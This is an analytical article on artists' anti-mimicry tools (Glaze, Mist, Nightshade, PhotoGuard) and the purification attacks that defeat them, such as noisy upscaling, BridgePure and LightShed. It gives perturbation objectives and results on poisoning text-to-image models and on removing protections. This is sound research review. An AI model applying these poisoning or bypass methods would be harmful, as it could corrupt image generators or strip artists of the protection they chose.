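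Glaze first picks a target style *T*. It computes the average position of the artist's works in feature space, ranks a large set of known styles by their distance from it, and chooses at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These styles differ clearly from the artist's own without being the most distant. Glaze then redraws each artwork *x* in the target style, which gives the picture Ω(*x*, *T*), and searches for the perturbation *δ* that minimises

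‖Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)) − Φ(*x* + *δ*)‖² + *α* · max(LPIPS(*x*, *x* + *δ*) − *p*, 0).

Φ is the encoder of a public image generator, which serves as the surrogate model, and LPIPS is the measure of visible difference that LowKey also uses. The second term is zero while the visible difference stays within the budget *p*, and *α* sets how heavily the search penalises any excess. Because the artwork and its redrawn copy show the same scene, changing anything except style does little to improve the objective. Processing one picture took about a minute on a graphics card in 2023, or seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

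Suppose an artist applies Glaze to her charcoal portraits, and the program picks Van Gogh's oil paintings as the target. Visitors to her website still see charcoal. When an image model is trained on the portraits, its encoder produces features closer to those of thick oil paint, and its denoiser learns to associate those features with her name. A forger who then asks the model for a portrait in her style gets a mixture of charcoal and oil paint.

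Shan and colleagues argued that Glaze would survive the kind of training that had defeated Fawkes because even a partial change in style would protect an artist. Face recognition outputs a name that is either right or wrong, so a weakened cloak may have no effect. An image generator's output varies continuously, so a weakened perturbation still alters the picture somewhat, and a forger has little use for an imitation that is slightly off.

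### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Mist, an open-source tool that Liang and Wu released in 2023, can also attack the encoder. Its target is a single fixed picture for every artwork, by default a dense pattern made of the word "MIST". A model fine-tuned on the protected pictures tends to reproduce blocks of that pattern. A second mode instead makes the denoiser's prediction error as large as possible, and the default mode combines both by maximising

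*w* · ‖*ε* − *ε_θ*(*z_t*, *t*, *c*)‖² − ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x* + *δ*)‖,

where *y* is the target picture and *w* sets the balance between the two aims.

Liang and Wu combined Mist's modes because each worked best against a different way of imitating art. They also tested the effect of cropping protected pictures and enlarging what remained. They scored how far the generated images overlapped with the originals. Under one common fine-tuning method, the score was 0.88 for unprotected art and 0.10 for art protected with the default mode, but cropping and enlarging the protected art raised its score to 0.72. They still concluded from sample pictures that Mist was the only tool in their comparison, which included Glaze, that worked after this step.

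Anti-DreamBooth targets only the denoiser. It was designed to stop people from generating fake pictures of a person, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also works against style mimicry. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so a perturbation computed against the original one soon stops working. To prepare the perturbation for these changes, Anti-DreamBooth fine-tunes a surrogate model for a few steps, adjusts the perturbation to increase that model's error, and repeats the cycle. This simulates a forger's training, although a real forger may train differently.

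### The 92% and 85% figures

Shan and colleagues reported, based on two surveys of artists, that Glaze succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% against countermeasures. Each participant saw four original works by an artist next to four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". The imitations covered four living and nine historical artists, and at least ten participants rated each attempt. The first survey had 1,156 participants, and 151 of them also took the second, which covered the countermeasures.

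| What the forger did | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on unprotected art | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuned on Glazed art | 93.3% |
| Used Scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service | 92.1–92.5% |
| Used a model with a different encoder from the surrogate | at least 90.2% |
| Trained the model to resist Glaze, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with cloaks | at least 88.7% |
| Added noise to the pictures or compressed them | at least 87.4% |
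| Obtained unprotected versions of three-quarters of the pictures | 87.2% |
| Compressed the pictures, then upscaled the imitations | at least 85.3% |

A separate figure of 92%, which is easy to confuse with these, is the share of artists who would post the altered version of a picture instead of the original.

Artists are good judges of style and are the people mimicry harms, but 88% of the participating artists also said they wanted to use Glaze, so they were rating a tool they hoped would work. The scale also combined two outcomes, since participants counted protection as successful if the imitation either missed the style or was ugly. A forger can defeat the second kind of protection by cleaning up the image.

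One weakness of the test behind the 85% figure is that Shan and colleagues did not try upscaling the pictures before training, as a later attack did. The forger in their test instead upscaled the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from the altered pictures.

Glaze's developers did not expect it to remain secure in the long run. They also acknowledged that a forger can imitate an established artist using works collected before Glaze existed. In their survey, over 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than 25% to their online pictures within a year. Even if these artists used Glaze on every new picture, most of their online work would still be unprotected at the end of that year.

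### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's objections

IMPRESS was the first purification method designed specifically against these tools. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, noticed that a generator can compress an ordinary picture and rebuild it almost unchanged, but rebuilds a Glazed picture differently. In their example, a protected Monet came back looking more like Picasso's Cubism. They used this inconsistency as a guide to the original, searching for a purified picture *x* that minimises

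‖*x* − *D*(Φ(*x*))‖² + *α* · max(LPIPS(*x*, *x_g*) − *p*, 0).

*D* is the decoder, which turns features back into a picture, and *x_g* is the Glazed artwork. The first term favors a picture that changes little when compressed and rebuilt, and the second keeps it close to the artwork that the forger downloaded. Cao and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on purified pictures could imitate Monet again. They also added the same consistency measure to the protection, as a tool maker might in response, but found it difficult to produce perturbations that still worked.

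The Glaze team replied in December 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the attack with code from its makers and raised three objections:

- The original tests had concentrated on artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the model knew before anyone fine-tuned it. Imitations of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, still contained many flaws after purification.
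- IMPRESS did badly on smooth painting styles such as realism, even for historical artists, and it blurred unprotected pictures.
- Cao and colleagues had measured success with OpenAI's CLIP model, by checking whether it assigned an imitation to the right genre. A very poor Cubist imitation still counts as Cubist on this measure.

The first objection matters most, because a good imitation of Monet from a model already trained on his work is little evidence about Glaze. The third is also sound, although the Glaze team had used a similar CLIP measure as a secondary test in its own paper and dropped it only in October 2023. The evidence against IMPRESS consisted of sample pictures for four artists, chosen by the Glaze team. Neither side had asked independent judges to compare imitations.

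### A user study of three tools

In a study released in June 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist's encoder mode and Anti-DreamBooth on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They assumed that the artist had protected every picture, which favours the artist because a real forger can often find unprotected ones. For every combination of tool and attack, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, and prompted it for images of ten subjects, such as "a shoe" and "an astronaut riding a horse".

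Five annotators judged each result. They saw two imitations of the same subject in the same artist's style, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on unprotected art. One question asked which image had higher quality, and another asked which better fitted the artist's style. For each artist and question, the success rate was

number of judgements that preferred the imitation of protected art ÷ (10 subjects × 5 annotators).

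The success rate is the share of annotators' judgements that favour the imitation of protected art over the imitation of unprotected art, not the share of imitations that worked. If 20 of the 50 judgements favour the imitation of protected art, the rate is 40%. A rate of 50% would mean that people could not tell the difference, so the protection had achieved nothing, while perfect protection would give a rate near zero.

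The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with four kinds of processing. The simplest adds random noise to the protected pictures. DiffPure adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model. Noisy upscaling, the variant of Glaze's own test described earlier, adds noise and then enlarges the picture. IMPRESS++ builds on the method of Cao and colleagues and also steers the fine-tuned model away from the distorted style. The first three change only the pictures, so a forger could use them with a commercial fine-tuning service. The table gives average success rates for quality and style.

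| Forger's method | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Added noise | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
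| Best of the four for each image | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

### How much protection remained

Glaze did worse than its makers had reported, even when the forger did not try to circumvent it. Hönig and colleagues put the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning at 30%, which matches the result for style. They calculated that the original survey implied a rate of at most 10%, because annotators should prefer the imitation of protected art only if it succeeds or if the imitation of unprotected art fails. Artists in that survey had reported the first in about 6% of cases and the second in about 4%.

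The likely cause was an ordinary difference in software. Hönig and colleagues used a standard fine-tuning program. The program the Glaze team sent them ran an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper had stated, and it produced worse imitations of unprotected art. An artist cannot control which program a forger uses, so a protection that depends on this choice is fragile.

Noisy upscaling was the most effective single method, with a median success rate above 40% against each tool. Its average success rate against Glaze was still about ten percentage points below 50%, so the perturbation, or the damage from removing it, still made imitations slightly worse. The more complicated IMPRESS++ had no clear advantage, and against Glaze it matched the artist's style less well than ordinary fine-tuning.

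The figures above 50% in the last row come from an uneven comparison. For each subject, the researchers took whichever of the four attempts the annotators liked best and compared it with a single attempt on unprotected art. Choosing the best of four raises the score even if Glaze still makes the imitations somewhat worse, so the figures do not show that attacking protected art works better than copying unprotected art. The comparison is still realistic, because a forger can also try several methods and keep the best result.

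Across all three tools, noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. This is evidence against the Glaze team's objection that purification only seems to work because models have already learned the styles of famous artists such as Monet. Against Glaze alone, noisy upscaling succeeded an average of 43% of the time for historical artists and 38% for contemporary ones, compared with 32% and 21% for ordinary fine-tuning. Glaze may have protected contemporary artists somewhat better, as its makers said, but five artists in each group are too few to be sure, and noisy upscaling removed much of that protection too.

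Results varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling had a success rate of 12% for quality and 30% for style with one contemporary artist, and 54% and 58% with another. Some of this difference is chance, since 50 coin tosses often give anything between 36% and 64% heads. But the first artist was also hard to imitate from unprotected pictures, which suggests that the style itself gave some protection. Hönig and colleagues looked at cases where all five annotators had preferred the imitation of unprotected art, and in many of them neither image matched the artist's style well.

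A larger study has since confirmed that a method's average performance is a poor guide to how well it protects a particular picture. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks and found that the same method at the same strength protected them very unequally. Pictures hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. With one method at a fixed strength, about 18% of the artworks fell below the study's threshold on one measure of style, including nearly half of the most difficult quarter. Strong purification left few artworks above the threshold, whichever method had been used. The study did not test Glaze, but artists who use Glaze also have no way to check how well it protects a given picture.

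### Judges who were not artists

The annotators in the 2024 study were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The Glaze team had already argued, in its reply to IMPRESS, that such workers often lack the expertise to judge mimicry. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most of those they contacted were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. A few artists confirmed that the attacks worked on their own styles.

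Hönig and colleagues answered that ordinary people are potential customers, and an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies those customers. The Glaze team's own survey supports this, since several artists said they could spot differences between imitations and originals but doubted that the general public would notice. Customers' judgement is more relevant to lost sales, though artists' own judgement may matter more to whether they feel that someone has stolen their style.

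Careless annotators are a more serious concern. Random answers move the success rate towards 50%, which makes a protection look broken. Answers in the researchers' pilot study were barely better than chance, and they then added checks to remove unreliable annotators. In the final results, the remaining annotators preferred the quality of imitations of Mist-protected art only 9% of the time under ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests they could tell good images from bad ones. Some random answers may still have made noisy upscaling look slightly better than it was.

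### The reply and Glaze 2.1

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had finished. Hönig and colleagues tested it, with permission, on work by Stanislav Voloshin, who publishes as nulevoy. He draws in a cartoon style, which the new version was supposed to protect better. They found that it altered the artwork more visibly, but that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They compared sample pictures for this one artist and did not repeat the user study. They tested a second version of Mist in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

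The Glaze team responded on its website, confirming that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Its main technical objection was that the attack destroys part of what the forger wants to copy. The added noise covers much of the picture and the upscaler fills the gaps with estimates, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's detail. The team said that this damages faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures most, whereas flat, smooth styles such as anime and cartoons are more vulnerable to the attack.

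This explanation fits how the attack works and could account for some of the differences between artists. It does not undermine the averages in the user study, because the annotators compared the results with imitations of unprotected art, so any lost detail would have counted against the attack. The team had also begun its tests with its own version of the upscaler. After receiving the original code, it acknowledged that the original produced better images.

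In the note, the team announced version 2.1, with "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling, and promised a stronger update later. It showed the new version resisting the attack on sample pictures of different kinds but published no success rates. As with Fawkes, the update could not protect copies that people had already saved. The two sides also disagreed about whether to release imperfect tools at all.

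### Later attacks on version 2.1

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024; revised May 2025) provides the clearest outside evidence on version 2.1. Its attack needs a few unprotected works by the artist. The forger runs Glaze on these works and uses the resulting before-and-after pairs to train a small purification model that turns protected images back into unprotected ones. The model can then purify other works by the artist that the forger has only in protected form. The forger does not need to know how Glaze works.

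Wang and colleagues protected 20 of Voloshin's paintings with Glaze 2.1. They purified these with an attack that was given five or ten of his other, unprotected paintings, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. Without purification, the model's imitations were full of irregular patterns. Purification removed these patterns from the imitations and kept fine details in the paintings that noisy upscaling and other methods had lost. So for this artist, the attack largely avoided the problem that the Glaze team had pointed out.

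This test also relied on sample pictures rather than a user study. It used the same artist as the test of version 2.0, and the Glaze team considers flat cartoon styles like his the most vulnerable, so results might differ for textured work. For many artists, a forger could easily meet the attack's main requirement, which is a handful of unglazed pictures that the artist posted before using Glaze or that someone photographed at an exhibition.

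Glaze's perturbations also contain regular patterns that recur from picture to picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes these patterns as something that purification models can exploit, including LightShed, which targets both Glaze and Nightshade.

The Glaze homepage now offers version 2.2 for Windows, and the only new feature listed is support for newer graphics cards. There appear to be no published tests of this version. Since the homepage lists no change to the protection, the results for version 2.1 are probably the best guide to version 2.2.

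Independent results are scarce partly because the Glaze team has not published its code. Hönig and colleagues asked for the code but had to use the Windows program instead. *StyleGuard* (2025), which presents a rival protection method, used its own version of Glaze, written from the description in the Glaze paper, so its results may not apply to the program that artists download. Other researchers test Mist, which is open-source. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) showed that general-purpose image models can remove Mist's perturbations, but did not test Glaze.

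### Copying a style without fine-tuning

In all these tests, a forger trains a model on the artist's pictures, either by fine-tuning it or, in some of Mist's tests, by teaching it a new word for the style. Shan and colleagues designed Glaze to counter fine-tuning, which was the strongest method of mimicry in 2023. Forgers can now often skip training by naming a style the model already knows or by giving it a picture to copy.

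In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that could produce pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, when users asked for it by name. People filled social media with them. Glaze could not have prevented this, because it only protects pictures that have not yet been used for training, and this model could already imitate the style. According to the LightShed project page, legal analysts thought the studio had few options because copyright does not cover style, and OpenAI announced safeguards to block some requests for the styles of living artists.

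If the model does not know an artist, a forger can instead upload one of the artist's pictures as a reference and ask for a new subject in the same style. *StyleProtect* (2025) uses Monet's paintings to show that fine-tuning gives a more faithful and consistent imitation than a reference picture does. That gap may shrink as image models improve, and many customers may not need a perfect match.

This use falls outside the threat model that Glaze's makers set out, but Glaze might still interfere with it because the perturbation is in the picture itself and could mislead any model with a similar encoder. Soon after the launch, somebody tried to defeat Glaze with PEZ, a method that imitates a style from a single picture. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze held up, but they illustrated this with one painting by Karla Ortiz and a model from that period.

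Glaze computes its perturbation against the encoder of an open model, so the perturbation may transfer poorly to a commercial model with an undisclosed design. The closest evidence concerns Mist, which also targets that kind of encoder. When Pleimling and colleagues gave Mist-protected pictures of cats to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and asked it to remove the noise, it returned clean pictures that were good enough to train another model. GPT Image 1 could evidently separate the pictures from Mist's perturbation, and a model that can do that can probably also copy the style of a protected picture. Nobody appears to have published the same test with Glaze.

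## Nightshade: poisoning training images, and the LightShed test

Glaze is meant to spoil imitations of one artist's style, while Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago group, attacks the image generator itself. If enough Nightshade pictures of dogs get into a generator's training data, the generator should start drawing something else, such as cats, when asked for a dog. The group described the method in October 2023 and released a free program in January 2024.

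Nightshade gives little direct protection to an artist who posts a treated picture. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page advises artists whose style might attract imitators not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade. The tool is meant to protect artists collectively, because companies that scrape images without permission would risk damaging their models. The team's stated goal, which DailyAI quotes, is to make unlicensed data more expensive to train on, not to break models.

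### Why a few images might be enough

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned image generators by attacking one word at a time. Traditional poisoning attacks need to control close to 20% of the training data, which seems impractical when generators learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. An attack on one word has to outweigh only the images captioned with that word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images, they found that 92% of the words they counted each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000.

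### How the picture and its caption work together

A generator learns what "dog" means from pairs of pictures and captions. The crudest way to poison it is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs, but a person or a program that checks captions against pictures would spot the mismatch. Nightshade instead pairs a caption about a dog with a picture that still looks like a dog, but from which the encoder extracts the features of a cat.

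To make such a picture, the program starts with an ordinary image *x* of a dog and picks an unrelated subject as the target. It then has an image generator draw the target from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat", which gives the picture *a*, and searches for the perturbation *δ* that will

minimise ‖Φ(*x* + *δ*) − Φ(*a*)‖, subject to LPIPS(*x*, *x* + *δ*) < 0.07.

Φ and LPIPS mean the same as in Glaze's formula. The search is also similar, but Nightshade's target is a different subject rather than the same scene in another style. When a company trains a model on the altered image, the denoiser receives cat-like features with a caption about a dog, and training shifts its representation of "dog" toward those features.

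Shan and colleagues also wanted every poisoned picture to push the model in the same direction. If one dog picture pushed it towards cats and another towards toasters, their effects on the word "dog" would partly cancel. So they used the same target for all pictures of a subject and chose captions closely tied to the word for that subject. They used generated target pictures because these vary less than real photographs.

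Artists have less control over the caption than the researchers did. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the program suggests a one-word tag for the main subject, the user corrects it if necessary, and the tag should appear in the caption, the alt text or elsewhere near the picture. A scraper may ignore that text and use a model to write new captions. The poison may still work, because a captioning model that recognizes a dog will probably write "dog", which is the word the attack needs.

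### What the original experiments found

Shan and colleagues poisoned four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were pretrained models that they trained further on 100,000 clean images plus the poisoned ones. They then prompted each model with the poisoned word and used both a classifier and human judges to identify what the resulting images showed.

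Nightshade needed fewer than 100 poisoned images to control what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest open Stable Diffusion model, drew for a given word. Plain mislabelled pictures took several hundred. The attack also worked across models, succeeding at least 72% of the time when the researchers computed the poison with one model and trained another on it.

The damage spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the model's pictures of puppies and wolves, and poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled its pictures of dragons and its imitations of the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan. When the researchers poisoned 250 words in Stable Diffusion XL at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures for any prompt.

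The figure of 100 images is Nightshade's best-known result, but it depends on how the researchers trained the model. A word that appeared with 0.04% of the 100,000 clean images would have had about 40 clean examples, fewer than the 100 poisoned ones. At 100 images per word, the attack on 250 words would have needed 25,000 poisoned images, a fifth of all the images used in that round of training.

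Another result in the paper better indicates what an attack on a full training run would take. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, varying the number of clean images related to the targeted word, and found that the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as clean ones. For a word with 240,000 clean images, that means 4,800 poisoned ones, all tagged with the same subject and aimed at the same target. Thousands of artists acting together could manage that for a popular subject. Nobody has shown that the 2% rule holds for a dataset hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiment.

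Shan and colleagues also tried countermeasures that a company might already use, such as removing images that had unusually high training error or fit their captions badly, and replacing the captions. They reported that none of these stopped the attack.

### How LightShed finds and removes the poison

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented LightShed, an adaptive attack on Nightshade, Glaze and similar tools, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. LightShed detects altered images, estimates the perturbation in each, and subtracts that estimate.

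Like BridgePure, LightShed learns from before-and-after pairs, which an adversary can make by running the protection program on ordinary pictures. A network trained on these pairs can take an altered picture that wasn't in its training data and output only the perturbation. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the poison looks different from image to image, but "it's still the same process that is applied." Four years earlier, retraining on a tool's output had defeated Fawkes and LowKey in the same way.

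LightShed's network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Here the first half learns to suppress the content of the picture, and the second half draws the estimated perturbation, *δ̂*. LightShed then measures how much variety *δ̂* contains, using Shannon entropy:

*H*(*δ̂*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of pixels with the value *i*. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero, because every pixel is the same. If 1% of the pixels had one other value, the entropy would be about 0.08. LightShed flags a picture when the entropy exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.07 in its default configuration, so even a sparse estimated perturbation can be enough. The last stage is simple arithmetic, *x*_clean = *x* − *δ̂*.

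In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. The 99.98% figure is the detection rate, though publicity for the attack often calls it accuracy. The result very probably applies to the program that artists use today, because Nightshade's download page lists only one version after the original release, an April 2024 update that fixed a bug on Macs.

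Foerster and colleagues report that the attack also works against Glaze, and that a single model can recognise perturbations from several tools. A version trained on Nightshade's output could detect images from Mist and from MetaCloak, the successor to Anti-DreamBooth, without having seen either before. A new tool of the same general kind may therefore not evade the attack, though one built on a different principle might.

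LightShed was less effective against weak perturbations, but these are also less useful to artists because they do less to a model that trains on them. According to Nightshade's user guide, a lower intensity setting makes the changes less visible but also makes the poison less potent.

Removing a perturbation is also harder than detecting one. To flag a picture, LightShed only has to detect a perturbation, but to clean the picture, it has to estimate that perturbation correctly almost everywhere. In a 2026 user study by Pleimling and colleagues, a simpler method outperformed LightShed at cleaning pictures protected with Mist. An adversary who wants clean copies may therefore prefer a general-purpose image model, which needs no training on the protection tool's output. The LightShed project page offers its code only to researchers who request it, but a competent team could build a similar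 attack from the published description.

### Why the stronger poison leaves the clearer trace

In December 2025, a group at the University of California, Davis used an unmodified copy of LightShed to study what makes a perturbation detectable. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports that LightShed detected Nightshade 93.8% of the time and Glaze 50.0% of the time. It attributes the gap to the tools' different aims. Nightshade has to make an image of a dog, for example, resemble a cat to the encoder, while Glaze keeps the subject and changes only the style, which requires a subtler perturbation.

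The researchers' measurements mostly support this. They split the pictures into coarse and fine detail and found that both tools added energy at every scale, but that Nightshade changed the broadest areas more strongly and left sharper traces in the finest detail. Inside LightShed's network, the response to Nightshade persisted from layer to layer, while the response to Glaze faded sooner. (One of the paper's own illustrations carries a caption that ranks Glaze's effect among the strongest, so this last finding is less secure.)

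Both tools' perturbations follow the edges and shading of the artwork instead of resembling random noise. This helps hide them from people but also makes them predictable enough for a network to learn.

The paper presents the percentages as results for protected pictures, but its main collection had only nine pictures for each tool, and no number out of nine gives 93.8% or 50.0%. They match a different experiment in the same paper. The researchers took noise from six sources, including perturbations made by Glaze and Nightshade, masked it with six patterns at eight strengths, and laid it over one clean picture, which gave 288 composites, or 48 from each source. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

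| Source of the noise | Composites flagged, out of 48 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 48 | 100% |
| Nightshade | 45 | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 37 | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 24 | 50.0% |
| Coarser random noise | 20 | 41.7% |
| Coarsest random noise | 0 | 0% |

The 50.0% figure doesn't measure how often LightShed would spot an ordinary Glazed picture, because many of the composites contained only a faint or partial copy of Glaze's perturbation. Elsewhere, the paper reports that LightShed detected noise derived from Glaze in nearly all cases. The comparison between the tools is still informative because the test applied the same masks and strengths to both, but it used only one background picture.

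Strength alone also affected detection, up to a point. Across all six sources, LightShed flagged 30.6% of the faintest composites, 72.2% of those at medium strength, and a slightly smaller share of the strongest. Training probably mattered at least as much, since LightShed had not been trained to detect the coarsest random noise and missed it every time. A future tool might exploit this gap, but its makers would have to assume that adversaries would train on its output too.

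Artists who want to poison models and protect their style need both programs, and the University of Chicago tells them to run Nightshade first and then Glaze. But in this experiment, that combination was the easiest to detect (top row of the table).

### What a company gains from detection

A company that scrapes the web does not need LightShed's third stage, because it has far more pictures than it needs and can throw away the ones a detector flags. False alarms do little harm, since a company with a billion pictures would still have 999 million if the detector wrongly discarded one clean picture in a thousand.

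For the artists, the arithmetic is much worse. With a miss rate of 0.02%, getting 100 poisoned images of dogs past the filter would take

100 ÷ 0.0002 = 500,000

poisoned images of dogs, which is more than twice the total number of pictures that most words have in LAION-Aesthetic. A real filter would meet compressed, cropped and resized copies and would probably miss more than LightShed did in the laboratory. But even at a miss rate of 2%, a hundred times higher, the artists would need 5,000 images to get 100 through. Poisoning depends on numbers, so a detector can defeat it without being perfect and without cleaning a single picture.

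A style forger with only 20 pictures by one artist has to clean them rather than discard them, so the quality of the removal matters much more than it does to someone who can discard poisoned images. LightShed's near-perfect detection rate is therefore stronger evidence against Nightshade than against Glaze.

### Is being filtered out a win?

Shan and colleagues anticipated that companies might learn to recognise Nightshade images, and argued that filtering them out would in effect create the "do-not-train" filter many artists wanted in the first place. Artists can already use opt-out lists and instructions to web crawlers to ask companies to leave their work alone. Companies can ignore these requests without penalty, but poisoned images give them a selfish reason to comply.

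The group's own user guide is hard to reconcile with this argument. It recommends against labelling pictures as "Nightshaded" online because a label "will almost certainly ensure that it fails its purpose", as trainers would identify the pictures and filter them out. If exclusion counted as success, artists would have good reason to add a label, since that would be the easiest way to achieve it.

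The two positions reflect different goals. An artist who wants to damage a model, or to frighten companies into paying for licences, fails when a filter works. An artist who just wants to be left out of training gets that result for the filtered picture, but only because the company chose to discard it. A company that can detect the perturbation can also try to remove it and train on the cleaned picture, and LightShed produces the estimate needed for removal in the same pass as detection. As removal improves, companies have less reason to discard pictures. Foerster took the pessimistic view in a statement from the University of Cambridge, saying that creatives need to know "they are still at risk".

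Filtering also removes individual files rather than all of an artist's work, so pictures posted before the artist began using Nightshade still get through. If a company doesn't filter, it trains on the poisoned picture too, and any harm is to its model's ability to generate images of dogs.

For an artist who only wants to keep their work out of training, being filtered out is a real but limited success. It lasts as long as discarding an image is easier than cleaning it, which is likely for a company with billions of ordinary images but less likely for one that specifically wants that artist's work.

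### Has Nightshade harmed a deployed model?

There appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has affected a model outside the laboratory. Every demonstration of the poison's effect comes from laboratory tests in which researchers prepared the training data themselves. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade combined had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times by mid-2025, but that figure does not show how many poisoned images people posted, how many a company collected, or whether enough of them carried the same tag for the poison to work.

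The lack of evidence doesn't prove that Nightshade has had no effect. A company that found poison in its data would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders who notice that a generator produces bad images of handbags can't tell poisoning from an ordinary weakness. Nightshade may also have cost some companies money by leading them to invest in filters, even if no poisoned model reached the public.

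Still, there are good reasons to doubt that Nightshade has done much damage. Training sets assembled before January 2024 contain no images altered with the released version. A company can also test a new model before release and, if it draws cats when asked for dogs, return to an earlier version and look for the cause.

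## PhotoGuard and similar tools against AI photo editing

An adversary can make a fake picture of a real person with one photo and an AI image editor, without training a model on that person's photos. The adversary marks the part to keep, such as the face, and describes the rest in words. *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion* (An, Yan and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can turn an ordinary photo of two men into a picture of them in prison. The faces look genuine because the editor copies them unchanged from the original.

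PhotoGuard, which MIT researchers released in February 2023, adds a perturbation to a photo that is meant to spoil AI edits. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* that nobody can prevent fakes altogether, since people can also make them in Photoshop. They wanted to make convincing fakes difficult again for people without special skills.

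### PhotoGuard's two methods

PhotoGuard's simpler method misleads the editor's encoder, as Glaze does. It searches for the perturbation *δ* that will

minimise ‖Φ(*x* + *δ*) − Φ(*g*)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*.

Φ is the encoder, *x* is the user's photo and *g* is a target picture, such as a plain grey image. The editor then works from features close to those of *g*, so its output still follows the prompt but has little to do with the photo. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding picture based on a protected photo of two men, the editor produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

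The second method targets the whole editing process, *F*, and will

minimise ‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *g*‖², with the same limit on each pixel.

This method aims to make the final output resemble the grey image, whatever the prompt asks for. In the wedding example, the suits disappeared. The full calculation did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so the researchers approximated it with a few denoising steps. Computing the perturbation also requires a prompt, and the user can't know which one the adversary will choose.

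### What the makers measured and conceded

Salman and colleagues tested both methods on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same model they had used as the surrogate. They compared each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a drop of 3 dB means that the squared difference has roughly doubled. Random noise of the same strength gave 19.2 dB, the encoder method 14.9 dB and the whole-process method 13.6 dB. PhotoGuard therefore disrupted the edits far more than noise did.

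Two features of the test favoured PhotoGuard. For each photo, the researchers found a random starting point that produced a realistic edit of the original, then reused it for the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real adversary can try many starting points and keep the best result. The PSNR also measures only how much the two edits differ, and the edit of the protected copy can be different but still convincing. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several protections on photographs and artworks, and found that in most scenarios the editor still produced a good picture that followed the prompt.

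Salman and colleagues conceded that cropping, filters or rotation might defeat the perturbation, and that it might not work on future models. They proposed that companies that develop image editors offer the protection themselves and train each new model to fail on photos protected against earlier models. There appears to be no public evidence that any company has done this.

### Compression and other everyday processing

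Two months after PhotoGuard's release, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) reported that ordinary JPEG compression undid both methods, though blurring, rotating and flipping the photos did not. The evidence was a few example pictures. In one, the editor could place a dog in heavy rain once the protected photo had been compressed. The paper noted that compression can happen by accident, for instance when someone saves a screenshot.

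They also gave a more general reason to doubt this kind of protection. If people can still see what a protected photo shows, the information is still in the file, and human vision is one process that can recover it.

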